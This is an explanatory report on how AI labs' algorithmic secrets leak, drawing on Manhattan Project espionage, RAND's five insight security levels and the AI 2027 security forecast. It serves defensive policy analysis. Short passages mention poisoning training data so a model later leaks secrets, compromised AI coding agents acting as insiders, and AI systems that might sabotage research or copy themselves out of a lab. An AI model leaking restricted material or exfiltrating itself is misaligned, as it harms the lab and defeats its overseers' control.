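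These studies therefore can't give a useful range for the leaked share, because plausible assumptions produce anything from almost nothing to everything. They do suggest that a leading lab's algorithmic lead over its closest rivals is modest compared with the differences in compute. The lead could be modest because the lab's secrets leak quickly or because its rivals are good at inventing things themselves.

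Anyone who models an international agreement has to choose between these explanations without data to settle the matter. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) starts a follower country six months behind the leader and describes its progress like this:

$$\dot F_B = \text{own research} + \delta\,\max(F - F_B,\,0)$$

F and F_B are the capabilities of the leader and the follower, and δ is the rate at which the leader's knowledge spreads. A follower can stay six months behind by doing excellent research with δ near zero, or by doing little research with a large δ. If the leader stopped, the follower that relied on leaks would close the remaining gap and then slow down, while the one that did its own research would keep going and overtake the leader.

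## What the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept from the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test. Its physicists had done good work of their own, but they had also received thousands of pages of stolen American and British documents. Historians of the bomb, like researchers who study AI labs, therefore have to work out how much of a follower's progress came from the leader. The historians have much better evidence, because Russian archives partly opened in the 1990s and the United States has published wartime Soviet intelligence cables that it deciphered.

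### How the project guarded its secrets

General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, ran the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb with British and Canadian help. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, all the project's information was "born classified", meaning secret unless someone decided otherwise. Under compartmentalization, workers learned only what their own jobs required, and most of the roughly 125,000 people employed at the peak did not know they were helping to make a bomb. Groves put the design laboratory at Los Alamos, in the New Mexico desert, and the factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State. The Army vetted staff, and its censors read the mail at Los Alamos. According to the Federation of American Scientists, its counterintelligence agents worked undercover, one of them as a hotel clerk for over two years.

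Scientists had started to withhold results before the Army took over. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) recounts how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish his finding that graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and never discovered their mistake, which left them dependent on heavy water, a much scarcer material. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American journal in 1940, and the Germans apparently missed it. The American silence itself alerted Soviet scientists, who noticed that famous names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

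Compartmentalization was weakest at Los Alamos, where the most valuable secrets were. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, believed that bomb designers had to discuss one another's problems, and he let his scientists do so over Groves's objections. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who became one of the two most important Soviet spies, came to Los Alamos with a British team that its own government had vetted.

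Groves was hiding the project from Germany and Congress as well as the Soviet Union. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) says that much of the secrecy was aimed mainly at Germany, but warns that Germany's failure to build a bomb is not strong evidence that the secrecy worked. Groves also feared that Congress would learn the size of his budget and cut it. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that the FBI and Army intelligence shared the job of catching spies but distrusted each other, and that many of the best scientists sympathised with the Soviet Union, then an American ally. After the war Groves told Congress that his security staff had concentrated on leaks and indiscretions rather than on finding disloyal employees.

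### What the spies passed on

Fewer than 0.1% of the Manhattan Project's employees spied for the Soviet Union, and forecasters have since used that figure to guess how many spies work in AI labs. Most of the project's spies acted out of political conviction, and some were offended when Soviet officers offered them money.

| Spy | Position | What reached Moscow |
|---|---|---|
| John Cairncross | Private secretary to a British minister | Summary of the MAUD report, a British study that found a uranium bomb feasible (September 1941) |
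| Klaus Fuchs | Physicist in Britain, then at Los Alamos from 1944 to 1946 | Methods of separating uranium; a detailed description of the plutonium bomb (1945) |
| Theodore Hall | Physicist at Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb's design, plutonium purification and uranium separation (from October 1944) |
| David Greenglass | Machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the bomb's explosive lenses and a piece of its trigger |
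| Russell McNutt | Engineer on the Oak Ridge plants | Plant designs |
| George Koval | Radiation officer at Oak Ridge | Details of the device that starts the chain reaction, probably in 1945 |
| Alan Nunn May | British physicist in Canada | Reactor data and tiny samples of enriched uranium |
| Oscar Seborer | Technician at Los Alamos | Information on the bomb's design (1944–1946) |

The list may still be incomplete. Historians identified Seborer only in 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). It may also be too long, because Ord includes a physicist code-named Perseus, whom most researchers now think Soviet intelligence invented.

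Cairncross's report shows that the leak could start outside America. Britain and America had partly merged their programmes, and for a couple of years Moscow learned most of what it knew about the Manhattan Project through Britain, according to an interview published by the Nuclear Museum.

### What the information was worth

Some of the most useful leaks contained very little information. In the early 1940s no government could tell whether a bomb would take years or decades to build, so Ord counts a bomb's feasibility among the most important secrets. The Soviet Union enlarged its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on a bomb, and again after Hiroshima.

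Soviet scientists had considered only an even mixture of uranium and graphite or heavy water, so they also believed that a reactor would need enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 they learned from spies that the Americans and British were designing reactors that used natural uranium. They reconsidered and almost immediately worked out for themselves that the uranium should be placed in lumps in a regular lattice. They learned from the same batch of intelligence that a reactor would produce plutonium and that plutonium could fuel a bomb.

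That second discovery made a cheaper way to build a bomb possible. Natural uranium contains only 0.7% uranium-235, the form that a simple bomb needs, and separating it from the rest requires enormous factories. Plutonium is a different element, so chemists can extract it from used reactor fuel. According to Ord, the American uranium-235 process cost about three times as much as the plutonium process and yielded fewer bombs.

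Plutonium does not work in the simplest kind of bomb, which fires one piece of fuel into another down a gun barrel. The chain reaction starts too early, and the bomb fizzles. The designers at Los Alamos surrounded a ball of plutonium with shaped explosives that crush it inward, a method called implosion. The fuel needed for a chain reaction falls with the square of its density, so doubling the density would cut the requirement to a quarter. *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) calls the warning that a plutonium gun would fizzle the most valuable thing the Soviet Union got from Fuchs and Hall.

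Historians disagree about how much more the two men supplied. The historian Michael Gordin said in a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010) that they gave only the basic idea of implosion, without scales or formulas. Ord describes Fuchs's material as very detailed, and the documents support him. According to The New York Review of Books, an October 1945 report to Lavrentiy Beria, the security chief in charge of the Soviet bomb project, gave the density of the plutonium and was equally specific about the rest of the design.

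Soviet secrecy reduced the value of such reports, however, because few Soviet scientists saw them. Beria feared that the Americans had planted false information, and only the heads of large laboratories and their deputies could read the stolen papers. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not reveal his sources to colleagues, so he suggested promising lines of research in meetings and let them do the work, according to the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995).

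### What the Soviet Union had to find and build

Documents could not supply uranium, which Gordin calls the bottleneck of the Soviet project. By his figure, Groves had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known deposits. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviet Union had a couple of tonnes. Kurchatov thought the uranium that Soviet troops later captured in Germany had brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year. In the longer run, low-grade ore is too common for anyone to control.

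Building the factories was an even larger obstacle. Oak Ridge and Hanford together took 80% of the Manhattan Project's money, and Los Alamos took 4%. Stolen designs could save the Soviet Union some experiments and wrong turns, but it still had to build its own reactors and chemical plants and train people to run them. The United States had openly helped with industrial capacity during the war through Lend-Lease, its programme of supplies to allies. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's account of a history of the hydrogen bomb, describes how much it gave away.

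British scientists worked legally at Los Alamos, and some helped to design the plutonium bomb, yet Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Its government had committed to building one later than the Soviet government and with less money. Evidently, a country with knowledge from inside the laboratory still needed a government willing to pay for the plants.

### How much time the spies saved

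Estimates of how much time spying saved the Soviet bomb project range from none to about three years. David Holloway, who wrote the standard history of the project, thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, so the spies saved two or three years. Ord reports a common estimate of one to two years. The historian Richard Rhodes estimates two, mainly because the Soviet Union learned of the plutonium route in 1943 rather than in August 1945.

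Gordin doubts that the spies saved any time, because Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously, but he concedes that the spies "surely saved much uncertainty". *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one, which seems right. The Soviets also had two independent sources for the implosion design, which mattered to people who expected Beria to have them shot if the test failed.

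Spying removed about a fifth of the delay there would otherwise have been if it saved the Soviet Union one year, and about two-fifths if it saved three. These estimates of the time saved are historians' judgements, and none rests on a model of the project. They also measure only the effect of the spies, not the help the Soviet Union would still have had from Hiroshima and the published American material.

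American forecasters did worse. Houghton, in a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, writes that officials and scientists had agreed on 1953 as the earliest probable date for a Soviet bomb. Groves estimated 20 years, partly because of his control over uranium. That control was secret, so he could not explain his reasoning to people who disagreed. Many physicists guessed about five years, because they thought the science was obvious and knew how good their Soviet colleagues were.

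### The Smyth report

On 12 August 1945, six days after Hiroshima, the American government published a history of the project, which the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth had written at Groves's request. Officials thought that citizens of a democracy should know about the bomb and that the Soviet Union would soon learn most of the contents anyway. They also wanted to make clear to the thousands of people about to leave the project how much they could disclose. In the foreword, Groves threatened anyone who disclosed more with penalties under the Espionage Act. He also had Smyth name more scientists because he feared that people who felt overlooked would reveal secrets while claiming credit.

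Smyth and Richard Tolman, one of Groves's advisers, wrote the rules for what the report could include. An item had to help readers understand the project or be useful to science. Competent scientists had to know it already or be able to deduce it once they knew the project had succeeded. It also had to have no real bearing on making bombs, or be something that 15 competent people, at most five of them senior, could discover in a good college laboratory within a year. In effect, Smyth and Tolman estimated how long independent discovery would take and published what secrecy could not protect for more than a year.

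Most of the nuclear physics stayed in the Smyth Report. Groves removed implosion, the rest of the weapon design, the metallurgy and much of the chemistry, as Smyth's letters to Oppenheimer show (Wellerstein 2012, *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report*). He justified cutting the metallurgy by arguing that ordinary scientists could not do such work without materials they had no way to get.

Groves worried about the most advanced technical details, but his critics worried about the time a rival would save by knowing the general outline, including which methods worked and how large a plant they required. Szilard complained that the Smyth Report "clearly indicates the road along which any other nations will have to travel". Gordin thinks the critics were "more right than wrong". Soviet officials translated the report and distributed it widely. Planners used it as a checklist, and thousands of new engineers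 learned from it as a textbook.

Ord disagrees, because spies had already told Moscow much of what the report contained. He thinks the report mainly confirmed their information, with one exception. The first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can shut a reactor down. An editor removed the sentence from a later edition, and Soviet readers who compared the two learned that the problem was important.

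The two views are compatible because Ord counts what was new to the Soviet state, while Gordin considers what its engineers could read. A secret that Beria kept in a safe was less useful to a factory manager than a cheap public book. Groves did not know how much the spies had taken, so he could not know that the report and the stolen designs would fill each other's gaps.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

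Compute plays much the same role in AI as uranium and enrichment plants did for nuclear weapons in 1945, since both are easier to monitor than ideas. American officials reached that conclusion about nuclear materials in 1946, when they proposed international control of atomic energy through the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. Schweber and colleagues point out that the plan relied on controlling materials rather than keeping secrets, and that its planners knew very little about Soviet ore. Leaked information still weakened the control of materials. The plutonium route let the Soviet Union avoid separating uranium-235, the step it found hardest, much as a better algorithm lets a developer avoid buying more chips.

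Ord guesses that even a group with security as strict as Los Alamos's would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. The lower figure fits the MAUD report, which the British finished in July 1941 and Cairncross summarised for Moscow that September. The upper figure looks too low by Ord's own dates, since American physicists worked out the plutonium route in May 1940 and the Soviet Union learned of it in March 1943. The estimate also covers only the time an idea takes to reach a rival. The Soviet Union had the implosion design in 1945 but needed four more years to use it.

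An AI company would probably need much less time than the Soviet Union did to use stolen research. If it already has a large cluster, its engineers can put a stolen training method into the next run, and they can copy a finished program in minutes. The Soviet Union had to make new plutonium for every bomb, while an AI developer can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. But some of what makes an AI lab good may be hard to steal. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* gives the example of research taste, the judgement about which experiments are worth trying, and argues that stolen ideas matter less if progress comes mostly from training larger models.

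Groves also controlled the only project of its kind. Today several companies work on the same problems and hire from one another, so a secret is more likely to reach a competitor, and more likely to be something the competitor would soon have found anyway. Private companies have no equivalent of security clearance, and their employees face lighter penalties for leaking. On the other hand, the Soviet Union could appeal to communists in Western universities, and no government has a comparable advantage now. Nationalism, money or a belief in open software might motivate AI spies.

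The largest difference between the Manhattan Project and an AI company is that the company has customers. The bombs revealed little more than that they worked and that one of them used plutonium. An AI company earns its money by letting strangers use its models, which allows rivals to train their own models on the outputs (distillation). To match the Manhattan Project's secrecy, a company would have to stop selling its best models.

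## RAND's five security levels for algorithmic insights

A company can make its secrets much harder to steal while still selling its best models. In RAND's July 2026 report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what a lab would probably have to do to protect a particular algorithmic advance from a particular class of attacker. They leave each lab to decide which advances deserve protection. Their five levels are a rough tool for comparing defences with attackers, which they warn against using as a compliance checklist.

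### How RAND arrived at the levels

RAND drew on 20 experts, half of whom attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, while the rest contributed separately. It also interviewed eight experts individually and searched published sources for documented thefts. Most participants were security specialists. Three specialised in human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people, and only one in AI research. The panel was therefore better qualified to judge how secrets escape than how guarding them affects a research team.

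The experts judged which classes of attacker could use each route to a lab's secrets and whether defences could close it. RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 to 5 and adjusted the levels where the attackers' and defenders' scores were far apart. The text refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but that appendix is about compartmentalization and the scores are missing, so outsiders cannot check how much the experts differed on any one route.

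The report lists 44 routes in nine categories, which RAND took from its 2024 work on model weights. Attackers can:

- run their own code on the lab's machines
- use a legitimate employee's login
- break the system that controls access
- find a way around that system
- exploit weaknesses specific to AI software
- work through people
- get at data or networks indirectly, for example by surveillance
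- gain physical access to buildings or devices
- compromise a supplier

Of the 44 routes, 38 come from the earlier report. Five of the six new ones exist because people can see, hear or remember an algorithmic advance. They cover what former employees know, conversations designed to draw out information, surveillance from outside or inside a building, and looking at someone's screen, which would not be enough to steal a file of model weights. The report cites a 2016 experiment at 46 companies in which testers tried to obtain sensitive information just by looking. They succeeded in 91% of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. The sixth new route is tampering with training data so that a model later leaks secrets.

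The experts thought even amateurs could use several of the routes, such as exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, because these depend more on the lab's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

### What makes an advance hard to guard

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that affect how well a lab can protect an advance. Size matters because a short idea is easy to remember and repeat. Access is how many people need the advance to do their jobs. The medium is where the advance exists, such as in code, documents or someone's memory, and it determines which kinds of theft could work. Observability is how much outsiders can infer from the product.

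How much an attacker would want the advance also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the advance works on other models, hardware and tasks. Its shelf life ends when something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently.

The table applies these properties to three kinds of advance. RAND does not rate individual advances this way, so most of the entries are judgements.

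| Property | The transformer, had its inventors kept it secret | A training recipe | A large engineering pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A few sentences | Several pages of settings and reasons | Tens of thousands of lines of code |
| Access | Almost everyone who builds or runs the models | The training team and people who plan its work | Many engineers, few of whom know all of it |
| Medium | Memory, code and the weights themselves | Documents, settings files and memory | Mostly code |
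| Observability | Partial, from a model's speed and behaviour | Very low | Very low |
| Transferability | High | Medium, since some settings suit one size of model | Low, if engineers wrote it for particular chips |
| Shelf life | Years | Probably months | As long as the lab uses the same kind of hardware |

The transformer would have been the hardest of the three to keep secret and the most valuable to steal. RAND found that an insight's value and its ease of defence do not go together, so a lab cannot assume its best advances are its safest, or solve the problem by protecting a few obvious ones. This finding is an expert judgement, since RAND measured neither.

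Being large protects an advance less than the report implies. An employee can't repeat a whole pipeline in conversation, but can copy the files or publish them by accident, as happened with Claude Code. A pipeline also contains ideas that are much shorter than its code.

Each of RAND's insight security levels (ISLs) covers the whole lab. RAND doesn't match defences to types of advance because a lab usually holds the same advance in several forms, and each form needs a different defence.

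### One request at every level

The levels differ most in how strictly they compartmentalize secrets. RAND illustrates this with a fictional company whose training team has found a recipe that needs much less compute than competitors' methods. Dr. Chen, who works on the team that chooses training data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of data.

With no protection, she asks a colleague for the recipe on a chat service. The colleague pastes all of it into a channel that dozens of people can read, and she saves it on her laptop. An attacker who gets into any of those accounts can read the recipe, and the company does not know how many copies exist.

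ISL1 should stop amateurs. It adds very little to the protections for weights, mainly software that watches for intruders on staff computers and the company network. Researchers would hardly notice it. The company now encrypts and logs Dr. Chen's messages, but she and every other employee can still open the training team's files and read the full recipe, so a thief would need only one stolen password to get it. RAND labels this level "current best practice". Google may have been in a similar position when Linwei Ding copied its files, if his lawyers were right about how many people could open them.

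ISL2 should stop most professional hackers who are looking for easy targets. The lab shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it, but relies on managers' discipline to enforce this. It trains staff to recognise attempts to get information out of them and promptly cancels departing employees' access. It also keeps its secrets out of the training data of models that outsiders can use. Dr. Chen now asks her manager, who asks the head of the training team, who sends her a summary of how the recipe responds to different data, which is all she needs. RAND considers ISL2 cheap and thinks many developers already meet it or should want to.

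ISL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Each compartment gets a codeword, a list of authorised people and its own confidentiality agreement, and software keeps everyone else out. The lab bans personal devices and removable drives from research work, screens new employees, and monitors accounts for unusual behaviour. Controls on copying text between programs would also have made Ding's method harder to use.

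In the example, the training team is now ALPINE and Dr. Chen's team is SUMMIT. An ALPINE researcher writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. The monitoring system raises an alert because ALPINE has never sent anything to SUMMIT before. An insider who tried to collect material from many compartments would set off many such alerts. Researchers would notice the restrictions at this level, but RAND says security-conscious defence contractors already work under similar ones.

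ISL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state cyber groups. Employees must report personal relationships that might expose them to pressure and get approval for foreign travel. The company reviews their publications, searches them when they leave secure areas, and requires them to take holidays so that someone else sees their work. It disconnects its most sensitive systems from the internet and gives each compartment separate encryption keys. It may also plant slightly different versions of a secret so that it can trace a leak.

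Two ALPINE employees must now approve Dr. Chen's request, and her copy of the summary carries a unique mark. Any document she bases on it inherits the same restrictions. An attacker who controlled every SUMMIT server would get the summary but nothing else from ALPINE. A foreign agent employed at the lab would be limited in the same way, though RAND admits such people are hard to detect.

ISL5 is meant to defend against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Staff work on the most sensitive advances in isolated buildings that meet the standards of American intelligence agencies. They cannot work from home or belong to more than one top compartment, and they may have to live on site. Access is limited to people cleared by a single country, so an American lab might have to move its foreign researchers to other work. At this level, Dr. Chen no longer knows who works in ALPINE.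 Administrators who are not allowed to see the technical content forward her request, two ALPINE researchers write the summary, and a security officer reviews it. Two people then carry it to a handover point on a storage device.

Some ISL4 and ISL5 measures might be impossible without government help. A company can screen its own staff, but it cannot issue national security clearances, and secure buildings need official accreditation. Construction and vetting can take years, so RAND advises labs that might eventually need these levels to start planning now.

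### What compartments save and what they cost

Compartments reduce the value of a single theft much more when a lab's progress comes from many modest advances than when it comes from one breakthrough. Suppose a lab's secrets make its training 16 times as efficient, and it divides them among four compartments that each contribute a factor of two. If a thief gets into one compartment, the leaked share is ln 2 / ln 16, or 25%. If one compartment instead holds an architecture that contributes a factor of eight, a thief who gets into that one obtains 75%.

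The harm compartments do to research is harder to estimate. They work for Dr. Chen's request because she knows what to ask and a summary answers her question. But a colleague who had read the whole recipe might have spotted a mistake in it or seen another use for it. Oppenheimer relaxed compartmentalization at Los Alamos for much the same reason. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that keeping people in one compartment is especially difficult in AI, where researchers often need to combine findings from several areas.

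The experts saw insiders and other human sources as the main threat and strongly agreed that labs need to compartmentalize information. They largely agreed on ISL1 and ISL2 but were divided on physical protection. Some with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded buildings were worth the money, while most with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. Measures that would slow research were the most controversial. Both sides accepted that strong security is necessary and expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular lab's secrets are valuable enough to justify the expense.

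RAND gives no figure for the slowdown, but an assumed one shows that the effect of security on a lab's lead depends on whether its rival does its own research. Suppose a lab improves its algorithms threefold a year, and strict security slows its research by a fifth, reducing the rate to about 2.4-fold. Suppose also that security doubles the leakage delay from six months to a year. Against a rival that learns only from leaks, the lab's lead grows from 1.7 times to 2.4 times. Against a rival that does its own research at the lab's old pace, the lab loses ground by a factor of about 1.25 every year, and longer leakage delays do not offset this.

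Nobody can say whether ISL4 would strengthen or weaken a lab's position, because the studies of AI progress cannot show which kind of rival the leading labs face. A government might still want ISL4 for other reasons, such as keeping dangerous methods from spreading.

### AI agents as insiders

The workshop took place in 2025, before AI agents did as much of the labs' research as they do now. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that several labs report that AI writes most of their new code. They warn that these AI systems already have an insider's access to a lab's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one could subtly influence the systems it helps to build.

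Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may include a restricted method in its suggestions to someone who isn't allowed to see it. At ISL4, they would bar staff who handle sensitive advances from using assistants that send data to outside companies. A lab could also give each compartment its own copy of an assistant, as long as it didn't train that copy on the other compartments' secrets. This would be easier in one respect than compartmentalizing people, because a lab can delete an assistant's records when it moves the assistant to new work, but researchers who change teams remember what they learned.

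Restricting assistants also makes them less useful, according to Meserole (2026), who directs the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he suggests that in risky settings no single agent should be able to read private data, receive untrusted material and communicate with the outside world.

### Why RAND gives no leakage rate

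The report does not estimate how much of a lab's algorithmic progress leaks at any security level. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say they do not try to quantify the effect of stealing particular advances, although some forecasters have. They focus on weaknesses and defences, and assume each lab will judge for itself which advances are sensitive. That judgement depends on factors they leave out, such as how likely rivals are to make the same discovery and how close the competition is.

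RAND's levels can't be converted into leak rates. RAND defines each level by the operations it should "likely" stop, but doesn't give a probability for "likely". Even with a probability, the leak rate would depend on how often attackers try. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of at least one success. A successful operation might also bring back anything from a trivial trick to the lab's best idea.

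### Where the labs stand

No leading lab appears to have published its own ISL, and the best public evidence is indirect. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* carries a Reuters account of a Financial Times report in which two people familiar with the matter put the frontier labs at or just below level 3 of RAND's scale. Reuters could not verify this, and its account concerns AI models and does not mention algorithms.

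If the report is accurate, the labs are probably no higher than ISL3 for algorithms. Each of RAND's levels for algorithms includes the measures for the same level for weights, so a lab that falls short of level 3 for weights cannot be at ISL3. A lab that meets level 3 for weights would still need formal compartments and the other additions to reach ISL3. On this evidence, even the best-protected labs would have trouble stopping a standard operation by a leading state.

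Security for weights seems to have improved. When RAND (2024) published its framework for weights, none of its priority measures was in wide use, although labs could have adopted all of them within a year. These measures included keeping weights on a few monitored systems and running programmes against insider threats. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 controls that a lab could put in place within six to 12 months.

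Algorithms may have received less attention than weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent inspections of AI companies, cites strong product security alongside weak protection of trade secrets as an example of a mismatch. It reports that at least two frontier companies have had research secrets stolen and that further unreported cases are likely.

The industry says publicly that it needs no new kind of security. Meserole told the House committee in June that the new abilities of frontier AI do not "demand novel security practices", and recommended established ones such as access controls, testing and continuous monitoring. That advice fits ISL1 and ISL2 well. The measures at ISL4 and ISL5 are established in intelligence agencies, but few technology companies have tried them.

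RAND's report does not seem to have attracted detailed public criticism yet. Its most obvious weakness is that nobody has tested the levels against real attacks on AI labs. The case for each level rests on expert opinion, and only one of the experts was an AI researcher.

The proposed *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) focuses on the highest level and is intended mainly for a lab that is close to fully automating its AI research. Such a lab would depend less on selling its models, so it could isolate itself more. The current version leaves out measures designed specifically against AI systems that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab, though many defences against states would also help against such systems.

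RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes level 5 facilities for running finished models and says developers could build them now with proven technology. These facilities have limited connections to the outside, fixed software and very restricted physical access. A finished model can run under those conditions, but researchers developing new algorithms constantly change their software. A lab could therefore probably protect its finished models at level 5 well before it could do the same for its research.

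## The AI 2027 forecast of when a lab could protect its algorithms

RAND describes what each level of protection requires but not when a lab might reach it. The forecasters who have tried to estimate dates expect AI to automate AI research within a few years, and they think secrets will be worth far more by then.

### Aschenbrenner's case for guarding algorithms first

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned OpenAI's board about foreign spies, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI might be able to do an AI researcher's work by 2027, a milestone he called artificial general intelligence (AGI). He argued that labs had to protect algorithmic secrets from foreign governments years before they had to protect weights as strongly. A thief would gain little from GPT-4's weights, he wrote, but labs were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI,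 such as reinforcement learning and training on synthetic data.

Aschenbrenner estimated that American algorithmic secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. He assumed that algorithms improve about 3.2-fold a year, with further gains from post-training, and that American labs would be years ahead if they kept their secrets. At 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold advantage requires a two-year lead and a hundredfold advantage requires four years. A six-month lead gives only a 1.8-fold advantage. His estimate therefore depends on a much longer lead than American labs seem to have.

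He also predicted that labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. DeepSeek's R1 came out seven months later, but DeepSeek probably developed the method itself, so tighter security at OpenAI probably would not have stopped it.

*Situational awareness: a two year scorecard* (2026) grades Aschenbrenner's forecast of a durable American lead as wrong, because the best open models were only three to six months behind. That is too harsh, because he expected American labs to pull far ahead unless their secrets leaked. The small gap could mean that he was right about the leaks or that he overestimated how much the secrets mattered.

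Aschenbrenner thought labs could keep their algorithms secret. He guessed that only dozens of people at a lab need the implementation details of any one breakthrough, though more know the basic idea. Trading firms already protect strategies that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. He accepted that security might slow a lab by 10%, but argued that America would do better with 90% of its speed than with an advantage that rivals immediately stole, which is true only if the rivals depend on stealing.

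### Dean's test for a secure lab

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates AI research during 2027. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows about six months behind and steals what it can. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student who worked on the project part-time, wrote the accompanying security forecast, which is the most explicit attempt to quantify how well a lab can keep its secrets.

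*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) defines five secrets security levels, SSL1 to SSL5, which correspond to RAND's five classes of attacker. A lab meets a level if it has a 95% chance of keeping the matching attacker from getting more than 1 KB of the most useful 10 KB of information from the past month. In plain text, 1 KB is roughly 170 words and 10 KB is three or four pages.

This test is more precise than RAND's "likely", but it measures the length of what leaks, not its value. Suppose a month's ten best ideas each take 1 KB to describe. The best one makes training 5% more efficient and the others 0.5% each. If a thief gets only the best idea, the lab passes because only 1 KB leaked, even though that idea accounts for 52% of the month's efficiency gain. The 95% applies to a single attempt, so a lab that only just met the standard would have a 46% chance of failing at least once in a year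 of independent monthly attempts.

Dean considers algorithmic secrets much harder to protect than model weights. He says that stealing secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth, but his own figures, 1 KB a month for secrets and 2 TB a month for weights, differ by a factor of about two billion. The error doesn't affect the rest of the forecast, and the correct figure strengthens his point. A lab can make weights harder to steal by restricting the fast internet connections out of its data centres, but this doesn't stop someone from sending a secret in a short message.

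| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's level for secrets | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| OpenBrain's level for weights | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| Of those, compromised | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepCent's level for secrets | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

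The table shows SSL5 in December 2027, but Dean's text puts it in 2028, after another three to six months of work. Compromised staff are people who pass secrets to the other side, as spies or under coercion.

Dean expected American labs' security to change little before the end of 2026. He thought a fairly amateur attacker might succeed by bribing an office cleaner with $5,000. In the AI 2027 scenario, China steals OpenBrain's weights in early 2027, and the American government then helps the company tighten its security. The Chinese company DeepCent has little reason to hide its methods while it is behind. Once it has the stolen model, it isolates and monitors its staff, and for a few months it guards its secrets better than OpenBrain does.

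The last step to SSL5 has the weakest support. In a 2024 workshop poll, 15 of 27 participants disagreed that the government could bring a whole AI project to SSL5 within six months, even with over $100 billion. RAND thinks the buildings and vetting alone can take years. Dean's faster schedule depends mostly on superhuman AI running the surveillance and making the security decisions.

Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario, said in a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that the team tried to get the most important points right and then filled in many details that were individually unlikely. Dean's staff numbers are best read as details of that kind.

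### How many people a lab can trust

Dean assumes that 0.5% of the staff with access were compromised in 2024, rising to 1% in 2026. He says the lower figure roughly matches the rate of spies among the Manhattan Project's thousand most important employees, which was higher than the rate for its whole workforce. If each of n people is compromised independently with probability p, the chance of at least one compromised person is

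$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

| People with access | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 87% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% | 63% |

Ten participants in a 2025 workshop poll put the chance of at least one spy or coerced person among 200 carefully selected researchers on an American government project at 51%. That implies a rate of about 0.36% per researcher, a little below Dean's 0.5%.

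By Dean's definition, staff with access can see more than 10% of the month's top 20 KB, which is over 2 KB. One compromised person could therefore usually break the 1 KB limit alone. If 0.5% of staff were compromised, a lab could give access to only ten people and still have a 95% chance that none of them was compromised. Aschenbrenner's "dozens" would be too many, since a group of 30 would have about a 14% chance of including a compromised person.

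Spies are unlikely to be independent, since a foreign service may concentrate on one lab, or one recruit may bring in another. If compromised staff cluster in some labs, the chance that a given lab has at least one is lower than the formula gives for the same average rate. When a lab cuts its list from 1,000 people to 100, the chance can be higher than the formula gives, because a spy service will then concentrate on those who remain. Better vetting would lower the rate, but Dean assumes that tighter security and greater Chinese effort roughly cancel out during 2027.

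Dividing the secrets into compartments changes the result much more than small changes in the rate. Suppose each compartment contributes equally to the lab's gain on a log scale, each person belongs to only one, and a compromised person leaks everything in it. At 0.5%, the expected leaked share is:

| People with access | No compartments | Four compartments | Ten compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 71% | 39% |
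| 200 | 63% | 22% | 10% |
| 100 | 39% | 12% | 5% |

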